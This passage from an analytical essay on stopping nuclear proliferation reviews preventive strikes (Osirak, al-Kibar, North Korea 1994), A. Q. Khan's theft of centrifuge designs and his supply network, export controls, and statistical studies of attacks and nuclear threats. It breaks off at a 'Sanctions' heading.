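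Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, because China behaved cautiously with its new weapons and an attack might have hit the wrong targets. The United States later turned to trade controls to keep advanced equipment from the Chinese programme.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later, in August 1969, it was the Soviet government that threatened action against China's nuclear capability, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. The new American president, Richard Nixon, wanted better relations with China, partly because of its nuclear potential, though one historian argues that he seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

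Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant the threat. Prebeck (1993) writes in *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* that the border clashes brought the two countries to the brink of a preventive war. The reasons for Soviet restraint are less well documented than those for American restraint, but an attack had become much riskier since 1964. China now had nuclear bombs, and if a Soviet strike had missed a few, China could have used them to destroy a Soviet city. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the threat may have worked as pressure over the border, but it did not stop China from adding to its arsenal.

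### The raid on Osirak

Israel had a much simpler target in Iraq. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

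Israel first tried to delay the reactor by sabotage. In April 1979 its agents blew up parts for the reactor's core near Toulouse, according to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In June 1980 Yahia El-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer who led Iraq's nuclear work, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel. Time's *Attack* reported that the French suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Israeli planners also had the reactor's blueprints, which showed exactly where the core would sit under its dome.

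On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started running. The mission covered about 2,000 kilometres, and the Washington Institute notes that the F-16s were so near the limit of their range that they could not have fought off interceptors. All the F-16s returned. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

Supporters of the raid say it prevented an Iraqi bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. American officials, including Dick Cheney, argued that without it the United States would have faced a nuclear Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. How much the raid delayed Iraq depends first on how fast the reactor could have made plutonium, and the estimates Reiter collects differ widely. The last column of the table is based on five kilograms of plutonium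 per bomb, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time needed for 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without being noticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were due at least monthly. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, operators would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France supplied it. Reiter concludes that France would have found out and stopped deliveries.

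He may be too confident. Iraq had already shut the IAEA out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, although some French technicians stayed and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq's promise to admit French technicians ran only until 1989, the year before it invaded Kuwait. But Iraq would still have needed French fuel and would have had to extract the plutonium. In a 2006 article quoted by Media Matters, the political scientist Richard Betts doubted that the plutonium route would have been much faster than enriching uranium.

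### What Iraq did after the raid

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. She described Iraq's work before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by Iranians.global). On her account, Iraq meant to use Osirak to train its scientists in case it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not watch. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to having a bomb.

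Reiter agrees that the raid spurred Iraq on, but thinks a weapons programme already existed. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The source for that order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". A former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza also came to think that Hamza exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer's account is therefore probably more reliable, though Saddam clearly wanted a bomb before 1981.

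Saddam's behaviour after the raid is less disputed. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter puts the programme at 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The raid cannot explain all of that growth, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran and sped up the work again after invading Kuwait in 1990.

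Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was a ruin while secret work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing. *Osirak Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) quotes the American investigation after the 2003 invasion, which found that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s.

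In 1986, five years after the raid, Iraq therefore had a larger and better hidden programme but had not made any bomb material. Its scientists were trying several enrichment methods, including one from published American wartime work. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates uranium-235, and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected those to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

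Tamsett's best argument is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, after ten years on a route the raid had forced it to take. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had still not finished the explosive lenses or the neutron source that a bomb needs, so plutonium alone would not have given them a weapon. That answer is good but incomplete, because scientists who had plutonium would have had more reason to finish those parts quickly. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s, but it probably made Iraq more dangerous in the 1990s.

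That danger passed because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. According to Prebeck, UN inspectors kept finding and destroying nuclear plants that the 1991 air campaign had left standing, and Iraq had to let them in because it had been defeated.

### North Korea in 1994

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had one main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, with a reactor much better suited than Osirak to making plutonium. IAEA samples had shown that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted, and the CIA thought it might already have enough for one or two bombs. American planners knew where the reactor was but not where North Korea kept the plutonium it had already extracted.

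Prebeck, a US Air Force major, examined an attack in a thesis he finished that May. He drew up one list of targets for a single surprise raid and another for a longer campaign. He concluded that no single raid was certain to remove every weapon, and that the United States would have to stay in the region afterwards to deal with reprisals.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. The American government prepared to seek UN sanctions and moved to reinforce its troops in South Korea. North Korea said sanctions would mean war. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, had a plan ready to destroy Yongbyon with conventional weapons. But Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's prediction: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders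 expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut the reactor and admitted inspectors in return for the promise of fuel oil and, eventually, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. This was easier to accept than the Baruch Plan of 1946 because of the order of the steps. North Korea had to stop at once, but the spent fuel stayed in the country, and North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until work on the new reactors was well advanced.

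Five years later, in 1999, the Yongbyon reactor was still shut, and inspectors were watching the unloaded rods, now sealed in cans. But nobody had accounted for the plutonium extracted earlier, and North Korea was secretly seeking equipment to enrich uranium. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of seeking this equipment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

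The agreement had stopped plutonium production for eight years without a war. Robert Johnson had expected a successful attack on China to gain less time than that. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer credits engagement. The threat of force probably helped too, because it made the crisis urgent for both governments, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the oil and reactors. Washington never acted on the threat, and the danger to Seoul was a good reason not to.

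### Syria in 2007

Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed a design much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped. The Americans were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor and proposed diplomacy instead.

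Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started. It then kept silent so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid both retaliating and admitting what he had lost. As Israel had hoped, Syria did not strike back. It denied having a reactor, and soon cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of processed uranium. Syria refused to let them return, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

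In 2012, five years after the raid, Syria was in a civil war and had no known reactor under construction. In 2014 the Islamic State overran the area around al-Kibar, and it might have captured the reactor if the reactor had survived. This is the strongest argument for the raid, though nobody could have made that argument in 2007.

### Sites, retaliation and inspectors

| Case | Main targets | Likely retaliation | Outside observers afterwards | Five years later |
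|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 (no strike) | Several plants deep inland, one of them misidentified | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | Spy planes and satellites | A growing nuclear arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Little, because Iraq was fighting Iran | Inspectors, but not at the secret plants | A large secret programme without bomb material |
| North Korea, 1994 (no strike) | One complex, plus hidden plutonium | War against South Korea | Inspectors at Yongbyon | Plutonium production frozen, enrichment work hidden |
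| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Limited, and avoided by Israeli silence | One inspection visit | No known programme |

Each of Israel's two strikes hit a single unfinished reactor in a country that could not easily hit back. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. American planners had worried about this in China, and in the autumn of 1963 they tried and failed to get a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor there was hot. Neither China nor North Korea was as easy a target. Bombers could have reached Yongbyon, but not the plutonium North Korea had already hidden, and the retaliation would have fallen mainly on South Korea, an American ally whose capital was within artillery range.

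The two Israeli raids turned out very differently, and neither the number of sites nor the power to retaliate explains why. The Belfer Center brief suggests that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. This fits Syria well, since it seems to have depended on North Korea for the design. But a country that can already make its own bomb material can recover quickly and has a new reason to hurry.

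Iraq fits less well, because it too had bought its reactor abroad and could not make bomb material in 1981, yet it later built a much bigger programme. Iraq had oil money, trained physicists and a ruler determined to try again, and for ten years no outsider saw what he was building. Syria had less money and fewer specialists, and then a civil war. Israel could not have counted on that war when it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, so the fact that Syria apparently did not restart its programme is weak evidence that bombing a reactor usually ends one.

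Inspection is more dependable than bombing for keeping a nuclear programme from coming back, but only where inspectors can go beyond declared sites. The Arms Control Association argues that a country that bombs a programme must be ready to bomb it again, perhaps several times, unless the target openly gives up its suspect work and inspectors can confirm this. Each new strike is also likely to be harder than the last. According to Reiter, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from Osirak to scatter and hide their nuclear plants.

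## Stolen centrifuge designs and export controls, 1972 to 2004

A government that wants to hide a nuclear programme from bombers and inspectors will probably choose to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Kemp (2014) writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. An early Union Carbide study for the Atomic Energy Commission, later published by the National Security Archive, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium for a few weapons, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. From 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had an understanding to keep centrifuge technology secret, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took it home with him in 1975.

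### How Khan got the designs

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, German and Dutch uranium enrichment consortium. Within a week he visited the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers allowed this visit and many later ones.

According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, and left him alone with them for 16 days. On 15 December 1975 he left suddenly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers (Laufer 2005). A need-to-know rule like the Manhattan Project's would have kept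 him out of Almelo, but it might not have kept the German designs from him, because he needed to read them to translate them.

The Dutch had plenty of warning about Khan. Their intelligence service began to watch him soon after he started work, because he kept asking about things outside his job. His colleague Frits Veerman reported him as a spy. In August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium began ordering centrifuge parts from Urenco's suppliers. In October FDO moved Khan off enrichment work, but he kept his job for another two months and was not arrested. The authorities later jailed Veerman and interrogated him for three days, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the SP, a Dutch political party.

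Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had wanted Khan left free so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Lubbers said the CIA also pressed the Dutch not to summon him again. He was recalling events from twenty to thirty years earlier, and the Dutch government had denied in February 2005 that the CIA played any part.

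The Dutch also concealed the damage. An internal report of July 1979 found that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear power, the version given to the Dutch parliament in February 1980 omitted this finding, and the full report became public only in 2005. In January 1980, a British MP complained that the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, a part-owner of Urenco, about the breach (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*, 1980).

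### From the theft to a bomb

Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, two years and four months after Khan left the Netherlands. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft, it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. It did not test one until May 1998, about two weeks after a series of Indian tests. The test date reflects when Pakistan wanted to reveal its bomb, so the mid-1980s are a better measure of its capability.

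The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than five years after Theodore Hall's first report from Los Alamos. Pakistan, working from stolen centrifuge designs, took about twice as long to get enough material for one. It had far less industry than the Soviet Union, and besides the designs it needed materials and machine tools to build thousands of centrifuges.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long Pakistan would have taken without the theft. The Dutch inquiry said only that Khan's knowledge had probably saved Pakistan "considerable" time in setting up a pilot plant. As a rough comparison, Iraq began a centrifuge programme in 1987 from an old, unclassified American design. Even with help from German engineers, it had only one working machine by August 1990. The theft therefore probably saved Pakistan several years.

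Khan's knowledge of suppliers may have been worth as much as the stolen centrifuge designs. He later said, in a remark quoted by the Acronym Institute, that his "intimate knowledge of various countries and their manufacturing firms" had been an asset. In the early 1980s he also acquired the blueprints of a bomb that China had tested in 1966.

The United States briefly tried to coerce Pakistan by cutting off economic and military aid in April 1979, after learning of Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets, and it imposed no meaningful sanctions during the years when Pakistan was making the uranium for its first bomb.

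### Lists, licences and ships

Export controls are the main way to keep equipment from a rival in peacetime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to sell nuclear material and specialised nuclear equipment only under safeguards, but it does not list the equipment. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna under Claude Zangger of Switzerland to write a "trigger list" of items whose sale would trigger a demand for safeguards. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its first list in September 1974, the month Khan wrote to Bhutto.

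India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology bought for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters, including some outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, agreed in 1977, asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment technology and to control resale, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

A company applies to its own government for an export licence, and officials check the item, the buyer and the stated use. The group itself has no power to stop a sale. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a government that refuses a licence tells the other members, who agree not to make the sale instead. Governments can also try to seize forbidden goods in transit, which is called interdiction. The United States has used export licensing to control AI chips since 2022.

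Khan's buyers got round these rules in several ways. The early lists covered equipment made for nuclear use, but not the ordinary industrial goods from which a buyer could make it. The group met in March 1991 for the first time in twelve years, and added a list of such dual-use goods only in 1992, after discovering how Iraq had exploited the gap, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023). Advice was even harder to control. Dutch officials told American diplomats that they could not regulate most engineering consultancy, even for a project they knew to be a sensitive nuclear plant.

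Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* explains that the network also shipped controlled parts under false papers to places with weak laws, such as Dubai and Malaysia, and sent them on from there. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) points out that prosperous Western engineers and businessmen supplied much of what Khan sold, while Western governments did not fix the weaknesses in their export rules.

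Export controls still made some purchases slower and riskier. Iraq considered another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, but dropped it partly because it expected its orders to attract attention. According to openDemocracy, Iran bought a set of centrifuge designs from Khan's network and tried to buy the parts itself, but struggled and went back to the network in 1993 for finished machines.

### Khan's customers

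In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. He was also replacing his older centrifuges with a faster model, which left him with parts to sell. Laufer finds that Western intelligence services apparently missed this change from importer to exporter completely. If the CIA did arrange for Khan to stay free so that it could follow him, it still missed the move into exports that made him most dangerous.

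Khan's first known customer was Iran, which made a deal with him in about 1987. By 1995 his network had reportedly shipped it more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. In 1990 Khan apparently offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and turned him down. A state known for running stings can therefore keep a rival from acquiring technology even when it has no sting under way.

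Khan's dealings with North Korea are the least certain. He went there at least 13 times, and investigators suspect that he traded centrifuge technology for missiles from about 1997. He travelled with military officers, and defence programmes were exempt from Pakistan's normal export controls. Pakistan's government has always said that he acted alone. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more plausibly describes him as acting sometimes as an official and sometimes as a private trader.

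Libya placed the largest order. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in September 2000 it ordered components for another 10,000, or about a million parts at roughly 100 per machine. Khan's network got them from a factory in Malaysia, and an engineering company in South Africa built the system to run an array of centrifuges. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya also received a bomb design with notes in Chinese. Khan reportedly earned over $100 million from Libya alone.

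The network was hard to hide because of its size. The CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, penetrated it, and the CIA also infiltrated the Malaysian company. In the autumn of 2003 they learned that centrifuge parts were leaving the Gulf for Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. German officials contacted the owner, and an American warship escorted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Inspectors found components for 1,000 centrifuges but missed one container, which reached Libya the following March.

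American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among sixteen countries to stop such cargoes. The agreement may have made cooperation easier, but nobody would have known which ship to stop without the spies.

George Tenet, the head of the CIA, had already confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in a New York hotel room with details of Khan's dealings (Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs*, 2006). In February 2004, 28 years after the theft, Khan confessed on television. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

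### Why Libya gave up

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, renounced his nuclear programme and opened it to inspectors. Supporters of the invasion of Iraq that March credited the invasion for his decision. According to The Washington Times (2004), Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi decided to "come clean" after President Bush had shown how dangerous it was to be a rogue state with such weapons. Feith had helped to plan the war, so he had a strong motive to credit it with good results.

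The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* says instead that the seizure of the *BBC China* spurred Gaddafi to act. The seizure cannot be the whole explanation. By the time the ship reached Taranto in October 2003, Libyan representatives had been meeting British and American intelligence officers in London for months, Gaddafi himself had met them in May, and a joint team had visited Libya.

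Yet Libya did not cancel its order when the talks began. Parts were still on their way five months after Gaddafi's own meeting and seven months after the invasion. He may have hoped to trade away part of the programme and keep the rest, or nobody may have told the suppliers to stop. Either way, fear of an invasion alone had not stopped the purchases. After the seizure, he could no longer deny having a centrifuge programme, and he had to assume that the CIA knew about the rest of it.

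Gaddafi probably wanted a deal because of sanctions. The United Nations had suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, but the American ones remained, and Feith himself said that Gaddafi had spent years trying to buy his way off the list of rogue states. The Iraq war may well have made him hurry. Intelligence did most to make the surrender complete, because it reduced what he could hope to hide.

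Gaddafi also gave up less than the size of the order suggests, since Libya had no working enrichment plant after six years of buying. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him, and other governments have noticed. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp names American support for the Arab Spring rebellions as the kind of event that could make states reconsider the value of nuclear weapons.

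### Iraq revives a wartime method

Iraq's largest enrichment effort in the 1980s did not need stolen designs. In 1982, the year after the Osirak raid, its scientists began work on electromagnetic separation, a method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the effort, write that the scientists started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and that any research laboratory could buy the equipment without a special licence. Modern computer controls also let the Iraqis keep their machines running more of the time.

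When the Gulf War began in January 1991, eight of the 70 main separators planned for a site at Tarmiya were running. Davis and Kay calculate that all 70, working as designed, could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Their article's estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb looks too short. Iraq had been installing about one separator a month, so the other 62 would have taken five more years at that pace, and Tarmiya had made only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to just 4 per cent.

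Western analysts had missed the programme because the method was old. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that the United States had found the method slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and that most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. A country that wants one or two bombs can accept a method that would not have suited the American arsenal.

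RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) blames the declassification of the wartime work on the mistaken belief that anything the Soviets had found out might as well be published. Officials forgot about other rivals that did not have the information. The criticism is fair, but keeping the papers secret would have delayed those rivals less with each decade. Iraqi physicists knew the principle, and by the 1980s ordinary companies sold equipment that the Manhattan Project had needed to invent.

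Published information had limits too. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) reports, based on Khidhir Hamza's account, that Iraqi agents copied hundreds of documents in Western libraries, but that much of this material was unhelpful and led to false starts. Hamza is an unreliable witness, but Iraq's trouble with its old American centrifuge design fits his account. The Iraqis needed people who had built such machines, and found some in Germany.

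Kemp concludes from the histories of some twenty national programmes that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, like Iraq's separators, is now within reach of nearly every country, even without foreign help or controlled materials. He dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, Khan stole the designs when they could still save a country a good deal of time, and a similar theft in 2004 would have saved a competent country much less.

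### Slow programmes and bad managers

Most recent nuclear weapons programmes have not succeeded, which suggests that the technology has not become easy. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seven countries that seriously pursued the bomb from the 1940s to the 1960s, and all of them got it, in seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded by the time he wrote, in seventeen years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's programme was unfinished. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) set out his argument and debate it with him in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*.

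Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management. Scientists do good work when they have enough resources, control over how they work, and some pride in the project. Leaders who rule through established institutions tend to allow these conditions. Leaders who rule through personal loyalty tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines, or put a relative in charge, as Saddam Hussein did in 1987. Foreign help then does little good, because a badly run project can't use it.

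Khan's customers seem to bear this out.

| Country | First designs or machines from Khan | Position at the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | December 1975 | Enough uranium for a bomb since the mid-1980s |
| Iran | About 1987 | Main enrichment plant still under construction |
| Libya | 1997 | No working plant |
| North Korea | About 1997, uncertain | Extent of enrichment unknown |

But Pakistan also had Khan himself, who had spent three years working in the Urenco programme, whereas the others mostly received drawings and second-hand machines. That could explain much of the difference, regardless of management.

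Two of Hymans's reviewers raise other problems. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union had few impartial institutions, yet its bomb programme was the second most efficient in history. He also thinks Hymans did not properly test his explanation against two alternatives, export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. He blames Iraq's limited industry and the chief scientist's own authoritarian habits. Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies, which an exceptional manager can overcome, as General Nie Rongzhen did in China by protecting the bomb's designers from Mao's interference.

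The numbers alone don't show what caused the slowdown, because it began just as the treaty and the trigger lists arrived. Several early programmes also had foreign help that later ones could not get openly. China had Soviet engineers until 1960, and France built Israel's reactor. South Africa is the best evidence for Hymans's argument, since it built a bomb fairly quickly after 1970, when controls were already tightening.

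How well a country manages its program and how much foreign technology it is denied probably also affect each other. Kemp, who has little faith in controls, grants that they can make a country's internal weaknesses worse. Libya ordered a million parts because it could not make them, and an order that large needed factories, shippers and middlemen whom the CIA could recruit. A well-run country would have made more of the parts at home, leaving the CIA fewer suppliers to infiltrate. Export controls therefore cause the most delay in countries that were already the most likely to fail, and a government that credits its controls with the whole delay will overestimate what they can do against a capable rival.

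## What comparisons of many cases have found since 2000

Governments tend to bomb the nuclear programmes that look easiest to destroy, and to punish countries that have already refused to stop. It is therefore hard to predict from one success or failure how the same policy would work elsewhere. Since 2000 political scientists have tried to overcome this problem by comparing many cases statistically and by building mathematical models of when a threat should work.

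### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 to study when governments attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear plants of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a government as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorised one that never took place or asked another country to join in. The statistics supported their view that attacks are more likely when the two countries have fought before, when the target is highly autocratic, and when the two have very different foreign policy interests.

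Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes some little-known cases. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear country that was attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Britain, France and India built bombs too.

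The finding about past conflict is less informative than it sounds, because many of the attacks took place during wars. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osirak reactor days after Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times from 1984, as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Countries at war bomb many kinds of targets, so some of these raids would probably have happened even if nobody had feared a nuclear weapon.

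Attacks are also so rare that the size of the effect is very uncertain. In 2020 another team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which confirms the arithmetic. The 95 per cent range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict almost certainly matters, but these data don't show how much.

In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also concluded that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases seem to conflict with this. Kennedy's and Clinton's advisers worried a great deal about retaliation by China and North Korea, and Fuhrmann himself reports that Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they expected international condemnation. The conflict may arise partly because the data include attacks that governments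 only considered. A frightened government will study an attack whatever the likely consequences, and these may matter only when it decides whether to go ahead.

### Heavy water and the value of a raid

In a second study, published in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps compared 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's progress toward a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused short delays. Wartime attacks caused even less delay, because bombers missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

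The oldest cases in the study are the Allied attacks on Germany's supply of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. German physicists needed it to slow neutrons in their experimental reactors, and their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had it running again within months. That November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, and the Germans lost a few more months of production. In early 1944 the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water and equipment to Germany, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across a Norwegian lake.

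The Allies needed four operations over about fifteen months to end production at one plant and destroy its stock. The operations probably delayed a working German reactor, but they can hardly have delayed a German bomb, because Germany had no industrial programme to build one. The Allies did not know this at the time and had good reason to attack.

The same difficulty affects the whole comparison, because measuring a delay means estimating when each country would have had a bomb without the attack, and in most cases that date is a guess. Researchers also have to decide when to stop counting, since the Osirak raid looks better after five years than after ten. The Belfer Center brief adds that a raid can give outsiders a false sense of security, so they may watch a country less closely just as its programme becomes secret.

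### Whether nuclear weapons win concessions

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) bears on whether a country with a nuclear monopoly could get its way without attacking anyone. It examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that those made by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those made by other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at capturing things, and using them would badly damage the user's own interests.

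The main objection is that the data leave out demands that never had to be made. If weaker countries usually give way to a nuclear state before it threatens them, only the stubborn ones receive an explicit threat, and nuclear threats will seem to fail often. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and got the same result, but a statistical correction can only partly account for cases that were never recorded.

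Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Avey quotes Kroenig as also finding that nuclear superiority makes compellent threats more common and more successful. But one crisis can supply several pairs, so the 52 pairs are not independent tests. Both sides in these crises had nuclear weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when one side has them and the other does not.

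In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) object to treating crises as interchangeable data points. They argue that the outcomes depended on particular leaders and their mistakes, and that supporters of nuclear superiority leave out the concessions the stronger side made. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Kennedy had a far larger arsenal but secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz are not neutral, since they are arguing against a bigger American arsenal, but their objection is fair when there are only 20 crises to compare.

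A third study, by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, deals with monopoly more directly. Avey reports that they found nuclear states tend to prevail, and quickly, against non-nuclear opponents. They counted a success when the nuclear state won a concession or its opponent backed down. This includes deterrence, since an opponent that drops its own demand has been deterred. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence, so both results could be right.

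A demand to end a bomb programme is compellent, and the evidence that nuclear weapons help with such demands is weak. None of these studies examines that demand separately, though, and unlike most compellent demands, it can be enforced without capturing anything, because destroying the rival's plants would be enough. But conventional bombs can often destroy them too, with much less political damage.

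### Sanctions

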